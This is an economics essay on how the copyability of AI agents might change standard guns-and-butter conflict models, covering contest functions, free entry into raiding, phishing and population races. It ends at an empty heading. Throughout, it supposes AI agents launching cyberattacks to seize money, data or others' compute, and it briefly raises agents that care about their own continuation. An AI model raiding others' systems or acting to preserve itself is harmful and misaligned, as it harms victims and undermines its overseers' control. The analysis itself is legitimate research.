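# Producing and fighting among AI agents that can be copied

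## The standard economic model of producing and fighting

The economics of conflict studies how people, groups and states divide their resources between producing goods and fighting over them. In its basic models, each side has fixed resources, much of them labour, and economists work out how much a self-interested side would put into arms. AI agents, which are software systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, complicate these models because whoever holds a trained agent can copy it. The computers that run the copies can do useful work or attack someone. A side that can copy its fighters might put more into fighting, or less, or keep the same balance with machines in place of people.

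No published model appears to combine cheap copying, the cost of running the copies, and computers that can switch between working and attacking. People who make arguments about AI agents therefore borrow from a model that economists built for humans, and much of the disagreement is about which parts of it still hold.

Jack Hirshleifer, in *The Dark Side of the Force*, describes two ways of making a living. People can produce things and trade them, or they can take what others produce. Producing adds to total wealth, while taking moves wealth around and uses some of it up in the struggle. Vilfredo Pareto made the same distinction in 1906, but economists did little with it for a long time. According to Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, Trygve Haavelmo was probably the first economist to model the choice, in 1954, but that part of his work had no discernible influence.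 Hirshleifer and Herschel Grossman led the subject's revival some decades later, and Stergios Skaperdas supplied much of the mathematics.

"Fighting" here includes more than war. Hirshleifer (2000), in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict*, applies the same analysis to lawsuits, strikes, crime and redistributive politics. For AI agents, the nearest case is probably a cyberattack that takes money, data or computing time.

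### Guns, butter and the contest between them

The simplest version has two contenders, each fighting for its own share. A contender may be a person, a tribe or a country. Each starts with R units of a resource, which Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe as a composite of labour and land. It turns G units into "guns", meaning everything it uses to fight, and the remaining R − G into "butter", meaning everything people want to consume. One unit of the resource makes one unit of either.

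The butter of both sides goes into a single pool of 2R − G1 − G2, and all of it is open to seizure. To say who gets it, the model needs a contest success function, a formula that turns each side's fighting effort into its chance of winning. The usual choice is the ratio form, which Gordon Tullock made popular in work on lobbying:

p1 = G1^m / (G1^m + G2^m)

Here p1 is side 1's chance of taking the whole pool, and side 2's chance is the remainder. The exponent m is the decisiveness of the contest, and a higher m makes an advantage in guns matter more. If the two sides are indifferent to risk, p1 can also be the share of the pool that side 1 gets in a settlement, so the model applies even when no one fights. Skaperdas (2005) explains in *Anarchy* that two armed countries will often prefer to divide the butter in line with their chances of winning, since a war would destroy some of it, but they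 have still used resources to make the guns.

Side 1 chooses G1 to make its expected take as large as possible:

V1 = p1 × (2R − G1 − G2)

One more unit of guns raises side 1's chance of winning, and the gain is worth more when the pool is large. The same unit also shrinks the pool by one, but side 1 feels that loss only to the extent that it would have won the pool. It stops adding guns when the two effects are equal:

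(increase in p1 from one more unit of G1) × (2R − G1 − G2) = p1

With the ratio form, the increase in p1 is m × G1^(m−1) × G2^m / (G1^m + G2^m)^2. The two sides face the same problem, so suppose that they settle on the same amount, G. Then the increase in p1 simplifies to m/(4G), the pool is 2(R − G), and p1 is one half. Putting these into the condition gives m(R − G)/(2G) = 1/2, or m(R − G) = G, and therefore

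G = mR/(m + 1)

The two sides together produce 2R/(m + 1) units of butter. Each expects half, so the payoff to each is R/(m + 1). The two sides' choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by changing its choice alone. The fighting share, the fraction of its resources that a contender spends on fighting, is G/R = m/(m + 1), which depends on m but not on R.

If R = 100 and m = 1, each side puts 50 into guns and 50 into butter, the pool is 100, and each side expects 50. Without fighting, each would have had 100, so fighting wastes half of the total. If side 1 alone raises its guns to 60, its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 55 percent, but the pool falls to 90, so it expects only about 49. If it instead cuts its guns to 40, the pool grows to 110, but its chance drops to about 44 percent, and it again expects about 49. At m = 0.5, guns are less effective, so each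 side puts only a third of its resources into them and expects about 67.

The waste is so large because the side that arms bears only part of the lost output. When side 1 takes a worker out of production, total output falls by one unit of butter, but half of that unit would have gone to side 2.

The same logic has an odd consequence when the sides differ in how well they produce. Suppose that side 1 makes four units of butter from each unit of its resource and side 2 makes one, with R = 100 for both and m = 1. Guns now cost side 1 four times as much in lost butter, so it buys fewer of them. The formulas that Garfinkel and Skaperdas derive for this case give about 42 units of guns to side 1 and 83 to side 2. Side 2 then takes two thirds of a pool that side 1 almost entirely produced. Skaperdas warns against taking this literally, since the result weakens under more general assumptions about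 production and since rich countries are often powerful ones. But it does show that a contender's strength in this model depends on what else its fighters could be doing. (Where only the starting resources differ, it is the poorer side that puts a larger fraction into fighting, a pattern that Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, named.)

### Why neither side can safely disarm

Both sides would be better off if neither had guns. With R = 100, they would produce 200 units of butter and could keep 100 each. But Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, points out that under the ratio form, if neither side has guns, a side that acquires even the smallest force raises its chance of winning from 50 percent to 100 percent. In the example, a side that moves one unit into guns takes all 199 remaining units of butter.

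Partial disarmament is risky too. Suppose m = 1 and side 2 cuts its guns from 50 to 10, hoping that side 1 will follow. Side 1 now needs fewer guns, but its best reply is to cut them only to about 35. It then wins with a probability of about 78 percent and expects about 121 units of butter, while side 2 expects about 35, less than the 50 it had before. The total amount of butter grows, but side 1 gains more than the whole increase.

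An enforceable treaty would solve the problem, but the model excludes treaties because it assumes anarchy, where no court or government stands above the contenders and only force can back a promise. Real contenders vary a great deal in how closely they fit this assumption. Peace is also impossible in the model partly because its formula uses the ratio of the two efforts. Hirshleifer proposed an alternative that uses the difference between them, under which mutual disarmament can be stable.

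### What decisiveness means

These results depend mostly on the exponent m. The table, calculated from the formulas above, shows how m affects a side with twice its opponent's guns, and how it affects two equal sides that each start with R = 100.

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with twice the opponent's guns | Guns bought by each of two equal sides | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 33 | 67 |
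| 1 | 67% | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 80% | 67 | 33 |

When m is low, a side that doubles its effort gains little, so both sides spend less on fighting. When m is high, a small lead is valuable, so both spend heavily to avoid falling behind. Since they are equally matched, neither gets ahead, and the spending leaves both poorer.

One can also think of m as a measure of how much luck matters. Garfinkel and Skaperdas cite a 2005 derivation by Hao Jia in which each side's performance in battle is its guns multiplied by a random factor, and m is higher when there is less random noise. Hirshleifer treats the combat model of Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer who wrote during the First World War, as the limit of the ratio form when m goes to infinity. In that model, the larger force (after an adjustment for quality) always wins. When m is below 1, each extra unit of effort brings a smaller gain than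 the one before, but when m is above 1, the gains increase at first.

Skaperdas suggests that the Thirty Years' War, with its large armies and artillery, had a higher m than wars fought by the feudal levies of medieval Europe. This is plausible, but it isn't an estimate, and Garfinkel and Skaperdas wrote in 2006 that they knew of no empirical estimates of contest success functions. In *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2026) mostly set m to 1 for simplicity, and note that economists typically keep it at or below 1 so that a stable pair of choices exists. Economists thus choose m more for convenience than on the basis of evidence. The value of m also affects whether a conflict can continue without one side taking over the other. *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995) finds that anarchy lasts only if m, the decisiveness of conflict, is low enough and incomes stay above a minimum.

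In the simple model, half of all resources go to fighting, but real spending is far lower. Skaperdas and Vaidya put world military spending at about 2.3 percent of world output in 2023. That figure leaves out some costs, such as intelligence work and the long-term care of veterans, but including them would still leave the total far below half. The main reason is probably that all butter can be seized in the simple model. In the real world, the contested share, the fraction of output that someone can take by force, is much smaller.

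Secure property can be added to the model by letting each side keep part of its own butter and put only a fraction s into the pool. At m = 1, each side's fighting share is then s/2, a result calculated from the published equations but not itself published. A contested share of a little under 5 percent would be enough to produce military spending of 2.3 percent, though this estimate is unreliable because the world does not consist of two equal contenders. At m = 1, the fighting share is one half only when no property is secure, and a change in what attackers can reach may matter as much as a change in how well they fight.

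### The human assumptions behind the model

Copying most clearly challenges the model's assumption that R is fixed. A country can move people from farms to the army, but it cannot quickly increase its population, since a new soldier takes nearly two decades to raise and then months to train. Software can be copied far faster. Several recent papers draw this contrast. *AI and the Economy* (2026) describes AI as a kind of synthetic labour that works without fatigue and that its owners can replicate almost instantly. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) adds that a single successful agent can hold many jobs at once. Similarly, a single successful attacker could carry out many attacks at once.

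The formulas also leave out human fighters' fear of death and assume that every unit of guns fights. Friedman (1984), in *The Economics of War*, explains why this omission is serious, using the example of a line of men with spears facing a cavalry charge. If all of them stand, they will probably stop the charge and most will live. But each man's decision hardly affects whether the line holds, and he is safer if he runs, whatever the others do. So everyone runs, and most of them die. Friedman makes the same argument about modern infantry, who find it hard to aim carefully while hiding, and cites one source that puts the share of soldiers in combat who do not fire their weapons at almost four fifths.

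Commanders have many ways to keep soldiers from running, but most have serious drawbacks. Burning the bridge behind an army removes the temptation to run but also the chance to retreat. Posting a second line of soldiers to kill anyone in the first who flees ties up much of the army. Friedman explains the bright uniforms and rigid formations of the eighteenth-century British army as a way for officers to see at once who was leaving. A side with 50 units of soldiers may therefore have much less than 50 units of fighting. Friedman imagined an exception, a robot battlefield where every problem would be technical. Copies of an AI agent might come close to that, because an owner who loses one can start another from the same stored state. Whether they do depends on what the agents want, since an agent that cares about its own continuation could also have reasons to run.

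The third human feature is the cost of turning a worker into a soldier. The formulas also leave this out, since one unit of R always makes one unit of G. Converting people is less efficient than that because soldiers need training and equipment, some workers make poor soldiers, and the best candidates may be the ones the economy can least spare. Garfinkel and Skaperdas remark, about a simpler version of the model, that a rising cost of arms might be more reasonable to assume than a constant one. Compute, the computing capacity that copies need to run, could behave differently. If it is fungible, meaning that it can move between production and attack with little loss or delay, the same machine can write software in the morning and look for weaknesses in someone else's software in the afternoon.

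AI agents therefore break one part of the model, the assumption that the stock of fighters is fixed. They might fit the formulas better than people do on fear and conversion, because economists left both complications out.

### Contenders, copies and the cost of running them

Distinguishing contenders from fighters helps avoid confusion about what copying does to R. The ratio form extends to many contenders by giving each a chance equal to its own G^m divided by the sum of every contender's G^m. If a company runs a million copies of an agent and all of them work for the company, there is one contender with one G, which may be very large. If each copy fights for its own share, there are a million contenders, and the contest is different even though the machines are the same. A copy is a running instance of an agent, so the number of copies doesn't determine the number of contenders.

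Garfinkel and Skaperdas treat each contender as a single actor and set aside the problem of getting its members to cooperate. This is a large simplification for an army of people, as Friedman's spearmen show. It may be a smaller one for copies of one agent, but their cooperation is still an assumption.

The other distinction is between the cost of making a copy and the cost of running it. Making a copy means duplicating a stored file and loading it onto a machine, which costs almost nothing compared with training the agent. But running the copy takes compute, which according to *The Agentic Economy* (2026) requires electricity, cooling, chips, grid connections and physical buildings. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) reviews the economics of digital goods and concludes that reuse can lower a system's average cost, but that the literature does not support a marginal cost of zero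 for AI.

The running cost of a copy is like the subsistence wage of a human worker. If a copy brings in less than the cost of the compute it uses, its owner loses money by running it, whether the copy works or raids. Computing hardware also limits how many copies a contender can field. A contender whose machines can run 1,000 copies at once can store a million more at little cost, but the stored copies can't work or fight until it finds more machines or slows down the copies already running.

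For such a contender, R therefore most naturally means compute rather than labour. How fixed R is depends on the time period. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) treats specialised compute and energy connections as fixed or slow to adjust while AI lowers the cost of much else. Within a week, a contender is mostly limited to the machines it already has and any it can rent, but over some years it can build more.

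An AI agent might also take compute from someone else. The standard model excludes this, because the contenders fight over butter and neither can take the other's resources, R. An attacker that captures compute can use it to run more copies, which can attack again.

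## The view that copying multiplies attackers until raiding barely pays

If an attack brings in more than it costs to run a copy, someone has a reason to start another copy and attack. New attackers compete with existing ones, so each takes less, and copying continues until an attacker earns little more than its running cost. On this view, AI agents might put a lot of compute into fighting, but few of their owners would get rich from it. The argument combines two older ideas. The economist Robin Hanson argued in the 1990s that cheap copying would push wages down towards the cost of staying alive. Other economists have argued that when anyone may compete for a prize, the competitors together spend about as much as the prize is worth.

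### Copying and wages

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) wrote about uploads, which are computer simulations of particular human brains. He assumed that engineers would learn to simulate a brain before they could write an equally capable program. A copy of an upload needs no childhood or schooling, so the number of uploads could grow as fast as factories could build the machines to run them, as long as someone paid.

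His main example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't mind whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She agrees if the copy's life would be worth living, which depends on whether its wages, plus interest on any starting savings, would cover some minimum standard of living. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy can even borrow the price of its own hardware and repay the loan from its earnings. An upload who reasons like this keeps making copies until wages fall to her minimum.

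Only a few uploads need to reason this way. Even if most refused, wages for contract lawyers would fall to near the lowest wage that any upload would accept, and a large fraction of all contract lawyers would be copies of that upload. Hanson added in a footnote that there must be enough willing uploads that they can't conspire to keep wages high. He also expected some families of copies to centralise their decisions about copying, so that they could charge more than the cost of one more copy and recover what they had spent on training.

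Wages could stop falling at the lowest wage for which any capable upload finds life worth living, or at the lowest wage that covers an upload's upkeep. Hanson expected the first limit to weaken over time, since the uploads willing to work for the least would multiply the most and lenders would seek them out. But he did not expect uploads to become as poor as possible, because those who copied themselves just for the pleasure of having copies would eventually lose out to those who earned a better long-term return. An AI agent's owner usually decides whether to start another copy, so running cost is probably the more relevant limit for agents.

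Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* later put the argument into a standard growth model. While machines are too expensive to replace workers, wages rise with output per person. Once machines are cheap enough, investors add them as fast as the demand for labour grows, and wages fall as fast as computer prices. With values Hanson considered conservative, including computer prices that halve every two years, world output doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. Income per worker still falls rapidly if machines count as workers, but humans can become richer if they own a constant fraction of the capital.

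A more recent analysis from Epoch AI explains that the fall in wages depends on something else being scarce. If factories and other equipment multiply along with AI workers, wages can hold steady, and faster invention could raise them. The analysis still predicts a decline in the long run, because land and energy are limited, and roughly estimates a one-in-three chance that human wages fall below subsistence within 20 years. Wages could then fall as low as the cost of an AI worker's energy, which could be far less than the cost of feeding a person.

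### Free entry into raiding

Hanson did not apply this rule to raiding, and he saw "no clear military implications" in uploads beyond the speed of the transition and the general risks of change. Extending the rule to raiding is, however, a short step from his argument. Suppose that a copy can either work or raid. If raiding pays more, some copies switch to it and investors start new ones to join them, until raiding pays no more than work. Since copying has already pushed the pay for work towards running cost, the pay for raiding falls towards running cost too. Economists call this process free entry.

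Raiding may fit the rule even better than work does, because additional raiders only divide what others have made. Additional workers also compete with each other, but they can produce more goods, which partly makes up for the competition.

Phishing, in which criminals send fake messages to trick people into giving up passwords and money, offers a partial test of this view. *A Profitless Endeavor* (Herley and Florêncio, 2008) compares it to fishing in the open sea. Phishers draw on a shared pool of money that refills at a limited rate. Each theft shrinks the pool by at least the amount stolen, and by more if the victim becomes careful with the rest. A single owner would hold back to let the pool recover, but nobody owns it, so phishers keep joining until an hour of phishing pays only what they could earn elsewhere with the same skill. At that point, the total stolen only just covers the total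 cost of stealing it, including the phishers' time.

An easier way to attack helps the first people to use it, but only until others adopt it. As total effort grows, the pool of money to steal shrinks, and Herley and Florêncio conclude that phishers as a group steal less than before. Dark Reading's *Phishing A Low-Paying, Low-Skills Job* quotes Herley as saying, "The more automated, the lower the barrier to entry". According to that article, the average phisher made hundreds of dollars a year.

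This conclusion about total theft holds only if there is already so much phishing that more effort reduces the total stolen. Where there has been little raiding, easier attacks would increase the total before reducing it. Herley and Florêncio also had no direct records of what phishers earned. They argued from economic theory and from weaknesses in the surveys behind public estimates of losses, which they thought might be fifty times too high.

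Free entry can also take time to remove extra profits. Herley and Florêncio cite English privateers who robbed Spanish and French ships between 1625 and 1630 and at first earned more than their costs. Competitors held back because the work was dangerous and few people knew how much bullion Spain was shipping, but the extra profits were gone within four years. In other trades, people keep working at a loss because they hope for one lucky strike or misjudge their prospects.

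Phishing was easy to get into, and Herley and Florêncio mention a phisher who bought the necessary software for $60. If only one company has an agent that can break into well-defended systems, no rival can compete away its profits, however many copies it runs. The argument therefore applies best to attacks that many people's agents can carry out. Even then, the harm can be large when attackers' profits are low, since victims also pay for defences, repairs and lost time.

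*Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs* (Cornes and Hartley, 2002) analyses contests over a fixed prize in which each contestant pays a fee to enter and then chooses how much to spend on winning. As the fee approaches zero, the number of contestants grows without limit, and their fees and spending together use up almost the whole prize. One can treat the running cost of a copy as the entry fee. Suppose the loot is worth 10,000 a day, an attacker costs 1 a day to run, and m, the decisiveness of the contest, is 1. By the paper's formulas, 100 attackers enter. Each expects loot of 100 a day and spends 99 on extra effort to win it, which leaves 1 for its running cost.

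If m is 0.5, extra effort brings less advantage, so each attacker spends less on it and more attackers can enter without making a loss. About 5,000 enter, and each spends about 1 on effort and 1 on running costs. Attackers use up the whole prize in both cases, but here half of it goes to running costs, which a count of effort alone would miss.

### How much contenders fight when there are many of them

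In the phishing model and the fixed-prize contest, nobody has to choose between producing the prize and fighting over it. The guns-and-butter model includes that choice, and it extends easily from two contenders to n. As before, a contender stops adding guns when the gain from a better chance of winning equals its expected share of the lost butter. With n equal contenders that each put G of their R units into guns, one more unit raises the chance of winning by m(n − 1)/(n²G), the total butter is n(R − G), and each contender expects a 1/n share. The condition becomes m(n − 1)(R − G) = G, so the fighting share is

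G/R = m(n − 1)/(1 + m(n − 1))

*Contests with Size Effects* (Eggert and Kolmar, 2004) gives this formula for m up to 1. With two contenders, it reduces to the simpler model's m/(m + 1). The result rises with n because a contender that moves a worker from butter to guns bears only 1/n of the lost output, or 1 percent when there are 100 contenders.

The table applies the formula to a fixed total of 100 units of compute, divided equally among the contenders. Each unit can produce one unit of income. The last two columns give each contender's income in peace and when all of them fight with m = 1.

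| Contenders (n) | Fighting share at m = 0.5 | Fighting share at m = 1 | Income of each in peace | Income of each when fighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 50% | 50 | 25 |
| 10 | 82% | 90% | 10 | 1 |
| 100 | 98% | 99% | 1 | 0.01 |

In peace, each contender receives 100/n. When they fight at m = 1, each receives 100/n², since they divide the compute n ways and then lose all but 1/n of its output to fighting. If a contender needs an income of 1 to cover its running cost, 100 contenders can live in peace but only 10 can survive while fighting. Each of those 10 holds 10 units of compute and uses nine to fight and one to produce. An eleventh contender would push everyone's income below running cost.

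In the example, every contender has the same upkeep, however much compute it holds. If upkeep instead rises with compute, at 0.1 units of income per unit of compute, the peaceful limit disappears because a machine that works always earns more than its upkeep. The fighting limit stays at 10.

New contenders might also bring their own compute instead of dividing a fixed amount. But at m = 1, ten contenders with 100 units each produce only 100 units of butter in total, the same as one contender with 100 units would produce alone. Eggert and Kolmar also allow for gains from specialisation, which make everyone more productive as the number of contenders grows. At m = 1, productivity must rise at least in proportion to that number to keep each contender's income from falling.

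All of these results depend on n, and copies raise n only if each fights for itself. If two companies run a million copies each and all the copies work for their owners, the fighting share at m = 1 is still 50 percent. The share would reach 99 percent only if copies owned by the same company fought each other as readily as they fought the other company's copies.

Under the same equations, when there are at least three contenders, one that cares only about the total income of its copies could gain by turning them into rivals. Suppose that three contenders divide 100 units of compute equally and fight at m = 1, so that each expects an income of about 11.1. One of them then splits into two rivals with half of its compute each. Because the halves ignore the harm they do to each other, together they fight harder than the original did, and the other contenders cut back a little in response. The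 halves end up with about 12.4 between them, while the other two contenders fall to about 7.4 each. The others would then have the same reason to split. With only two contenders at the start, splitting reduces the combined income of the halves from 25 to about 22.

These calculations use the ratio form of the contest success function. In *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, Ewerhart and Sun examined the alternative, in which the difference between efforts determines the odds of winning. They found that when chance plays a moderate or large part, at most one contestant makes any effort. So the number of fighters does not grow in all contests, and whether it would grow among AI agents depends on which formula better describes their attacks.

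### What secure property changes

The fighting share approaches 100 percent only because everything that anyone produces is open to seizure. If the contested share is only s, a contender's income is

(1 − s)(R − G) + (its chance of winning) × s × (total butter)

Guns now cost a contender more, because each unit of butter it gives up would have been mostly its own. The same steps as before give

fighting/production = sm(n − 1)/(n(1 − s) + s)

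The following figures are calculated from the published model and are not a published result. At m = 1, the fighting share simplifies to s(n − 1)/n. If a fifth of output is open to seizure (s = 0.2), the fighting share is 10 percent with two contenders, 18 percent with ten and 19.8 percent with a hundred. It never exceeds 20 percent, however many contenders enter.

Raiding does barely pay in this version. With 100 contenders and s = 0.2, the contenders waste nearly all of the contested fifth by fighting over it, but they can't waste the rest. A contender that fights as much as the others ends up with 80.2 percent of what it would have had in peace, compared with 80 percent if it never fought and lost everything in the pool.

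The number of contenders that can survive changes even more. The next table again uses 100 units of compute, 1 unit to run each contender, and m = 1.

| Contested share (s) | Contenders that can cover their running cost | Fighting share at that number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0% |
| 0.05 | 95 | 4.9% |
| 0.2 | 80 | 19.8% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 49% |
| 0.9 | 15 | 84% |
| 1 | 10 | 90% |

Protecting property raises the number of survivors far more here than making attacks less decisive does. Halving the decisiveness of fighting to 0.5, while leaving everything open to seizure, raises it only from 10 to 13.

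Eggert and Kolmar found a related effect in a contest over a fixed prize, where contenders could spend their time on something nobody could take from them. Each contender fought less as more joined, although their combined effort still grew.

This reply's weak point is that it treats s as fixed. If thousands of copies search for weaknesses in software, they may find ways into systems that were safe when attackers were few, and s would rise with n. Someone also has to pay for security. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Boyce and Bruner, 2009) models contenders who can contribute to a shared system of property protection. Left to themselves, they contribute nothing, since each prefers to let others pay. A king who taxes everyone to fund the protection can end the conflict completely. Governments and the companies that rent out compute are the most likely candidates to fill that role for AI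 agents.

Human conflict also suggests that the contested share varies widely. Skaperdas and Vaidya cite Blomberg and Hess's estimate that conflict cost a large sample of countries an average of 8 percent of consumption over thirty years, but around half in many low-income countries. Skaperdas and Vaidya attribute such differences partly to legal protection, state capacity and social norms. They also describe how organised crime grows where the state does not enforce the law, and how gangs compete wastefully for the profits. These figures include destruction and lost investment, so they are not estimates of s, but they do suggest that the worst rows of the table apply to places with weak protection rather than to fighting in general.

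### Groups that choose how many fighters to raise

Human groups can't copy their members, but they can have more children. To explain how a society might outgrow its resources, de la Croix and Dottori (2007), in *Easter Island's Collapse*, modelled two clans that share an island's crop. No one enforces property rights, so the clans bargain. If the talks failed, they would fight, and each clan's chance of winning would follow the ratio form, with its number of adults in place of guns. In the model they always settle, so war is only a threat. A clan gets a larger share if it would be likely to win, but its chance of winning matters less when a war would destroy much of the crop.

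Before the bargaining starts, each generation chooses how many children to have. Children support their parents in old age and make the clan stronger, but raising them takes resources and the crop has to feed them. In the simplest version of the model, when one clan has more children, the other's best response is to have more too. De la Croix and Dottori call the result a population race.

Their numerical example shows how little a clan may gain from having more children. The clans start with 90 and 100 adults. If decisiveness is 1 and war would destroy nothing, the smaller clan has about 1.04 children per adult and the larger about 0.97, so the total population stays near 190. If decisiveness is 1.3 and war would destroy a tenth of the crop, they have about 1.47 and 1.36, and the population after one generation is about 267, some 40 percent higher. The smaller clan's share of the next crop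 barely differs, at 49.1 percent in the first case and 49.2 percent in the second.

The race can exhaust the island's resources over many generations. The danger is greatest when numbers strongly affect who wins and war would destroy little. De la Croix and Dottori contrast Easter Island with Tikopia, another Pacific island, whose population stayed at roughly 1,200 for centuries and whose chiefs preached zero population growth every year. They suggest that war would have done more damage on Tikopia, because people there had to tend their fields constantly and store food against cyclones. They also suggest that the island's sharp, rocky ground favoured defenders.

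The history behind the model is now in doubt. In 2024 the University of Copenhagen's *Easter Island population collapse never happened* announced a genetic study by an international team. According to the NZ Herald, the researchers analysed the genomes of 15 islanders who had lived between 1670 and 1950. They found no sign of a sudden loss of genetic diversity and concluded that the population had grown steadily from the thirteenth century until Europeans arrived in the eighteenth. The study does not refute the logic of a population race, but it suggests that the collapse de la Croix and Dottori wanted to explain never happened.

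Economists have since applied the idea to religious and ethnic groups that compete for political power. In *Strategic Fertility, Education Choices, and Conflicts*, groups have a reason to raise their birth rates when extra members bring a more than proportional gain in power, though promoting higher birth rates can backfire on them.

A population race differs from free entry into raiding because the number of contenders stays at two while each grows. It is closer to a contest between two companies that keep adding copies, though the match is loose. Everyone in a clan farms, so a clan becomes stronger without taking anyone out of the fields, whereas a machine has to stop producing to attack. Clans must also choose their size a generation in advance, but a company with spare compute can wait until a dispute begins to start its copies. Any race between companies is therefore more likely to be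 for machines than for copies.

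## The view that compute replaces labour and the balance stays the same

If two competing companies add machines at the same pace, perhaps nothing important changes. Each can run more copies to work and to fight, but so can its rival. On this view, compute replaces labour in the old model. Each side still puts the same fraction of its resources into fighting and wins about as often as before.

The argument for this view is that copies need compute to run, so compute limits a company much as population limits a country. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* roughly estimates this limit for OpenAI. It put the output of OpenAI's models in late 2025 at around 19 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day and compared this with what a person thinks or gets done in a working day. On the tasks the models could do, OpenAI had the hardware for about 7 million digital workers,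 with a plausible range from 400,000 to around 300 million.

Compute is also scarce, so using it to fight leaves less for production. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run AI models grows about 3.4-fold each year, while demand seems to grow about tenfold. A company that moves machines from paid work to fighting gives up income, just as a lord who called up farmers gave up part of the harvest.

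But compute doesn't stay fixed for long. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about 17 times as much compute at the end of 2025 as two years earlier. So the argument depends on what happens to fighting when both sides' resources grow a lot.

### Why growth on both sides may change nothing

In the ratio form of the contest success function, nothing happens. If both sides multiply their guns by t, side 1's chance of winning becomes

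p1 = (tG1)^m / ((tG1)^m + (tG2)^m)

and t^m cancels out. At m = 1, a force of 12 beats a force of 10 with a probability of 54.5 percent, and 1,200 beats 1,000 with the same probability. This property is called scale invariance.

The two sides' choices scale up as well. Suppose that both have ten times as much compute and put ten times as much into guns. The pool of butter is then ten times larger, but one more unit of guns raises the chance of winning by only a tenth as much. These changes offset each other, so neither side has a reason to change the fraction of its compute that it puts into guns. That is why the fighting share, m/(m + 1), doesn't contain R. At m = 1 it is one half whether each side has 100 units of compute or 100 million. The formulas for many contenders and for partly secure property don't contain R either. The balance also stays the same between unequal sides, provided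 that they all grow by the same factor.

This result follows from the formula economists chose rather than from comparisons of small wars with large ones. Garfinkel and Skaperdas suggest that scale invariance is popular largely because it makes the mathematics easier.

### When the size of a lead matters

Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, asks what should happen to the odds as armies grow. Suppose that two fighters against one win with some probability p. Should 2,000 against 1,000 also win with probability p? Or should 1,001 against 1,000, because the lead is still one fighter? The ratio form implies the first answer. The second follows from the difference form that Hirshleifer proposed:

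p1 = 1 / (1 + exp(k(G2 − G1)))

Here k measures how much each unit of lead affects the chance of winning. With k = 0.01, a force of 12 has a 50.5 percent chance of beating a force of 10, because it leads by only two units. A force of 1,200 leads a force of 1,000 by 200 units and has an 88 percent chance of winning. If this formula is right, a small proportional advantage that makes little difference between small forces can decide a contest between large ones.

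The difference form also changes how much each side fights. When the sides are equal, one more unit of guns raises the chance of winning by k/4. Putting this into the guns-and-butter model gives (k/4) × 2(R − G) = 1/2, and therefore

G = R − 1/k

If R is no more than 1/k, neither side makes any guns. Above that point, every additional unit of compute goes into fighting. With k = 0.01, each side makes 100 units of butter whether it has 200 units of compute or 10,000, so the extra compute makes neither side richer.

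Fighting could also become less important as compute grows. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a model in which the sides fight over a prize that already exists, such as a piece of land, instead of over what they produce. At m = 1, each side spends a quarter of the prize's value on guns. More compute doesn't make the prize larger, so neither side has a reason to spend more.

The table shows the fighting share of two equal sides in each case, calculated from these formulas.

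| Compute of each side | Ratio form (m = 1), all output contested | Difference form (k = 0.01), all output contested | Ratio form (m = 1), fixed prize worth 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 200 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 90% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 99% | 0.5% |

Both sides can copy their agents in every column, and they grow at the same rate. Only the first column supports the view that the balance stays the same.

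### Which formula fits copies

Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to suit battles on uniform ground, where both sides are fully informed and weapons never lose effectiveness. He expected the difference form to suit battles where there are refuges, information is poor, and victors get tired or distracted. Attacks on computer systems seem to have some features of both. Copies of an AI agent don't tire, but an attacker may know little about a target, and the victim may keep backups that the attacker can't reach.

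He also defended the difference form by arguing that an army gains most from reinforcements when they turn a slightly smaller force into a slightly larger one. He cited T. N. Dupuy's study of Second World War battles, which broadly fits this pattern. In the ratio form, the gains from reinforcements either shrink from the start or begin to shrink before the forces are equal. However, the pattern is evidence only about the shape of the curve, and doesn't show whether the odds change when both forces grow in proportion. A formula that used the lead as a fraction of the total force could have nearly the same shape and still give 1,200 against 1,000 the same odds as 12 against 10.

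A more useful way to choose between the ratio and difference forms is to ask how luck works. In the ratio form, luck multiplies each side's effort, so doubling both efforts doubles both performances and the same side wins. In the difference form, as Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya show in *Contest Functions*, luck adds or subtracts an amount that doesn't depend on effort. Doubling both efforts then doubles the gap between them, so luck matters less.

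Much depends on whether copies succeed and fail together. Hadfield and Koh (2025) warn in *An Economy of AI Agents* that copies of the same agent may make correlated mistakes, which don't average out however many copies there are. If a flaw halves the effectiveness of one copy, it may halve the effectiveness of a million. Luck then multiplies the whole force, as in the ratio form, so scaling up both sides equally doesn't change the odds.

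If the copies' luck is independent and their contributions add up, the same ratio of copies favours the larger side much more when both sides are large. For example, if each copy's contribution is normally distributed with a mean and standard deviation of 1 unit, and the side with the larger total wins, 12 copies beat 10 about 67 percent of the time. But 1,200 beat 1,000 almost every time, because good and bad luck largely cancel out within each side.

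Independent copies can still produce scale invariance if only the best attempt counts. Jia and colleagues describe a model of innovation by Michael Baye and Heidrun Hoppe in which each firm runs separate trials and the firm with the best design wins. Every trial is equally likely to produce the best design, so a firm with 12 of the 22 trials has a 12/22, or 54.5 percent, chance of winning. Its chance is the same with 1,200 of 2,200 trials. This is the ratio form with m = 1. The model might describe a search for one valuable weakness in a system, while a long campaign in which thousands of small gains add up would be closer to the previous example.

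Hwang fitted contest success functions to battles from seventeenth-century Europe and the Second World War, and Mildenberger and Pietri (2018), in *How does size matter for military success?*, compared four forms of these functions using battles in a virtual world. But neither kind of battle is a good guide to whether the copies of an AI agent fail together, which is probably what matters most here. Whether they do could also depend on the type of attack.

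### Unequal compute

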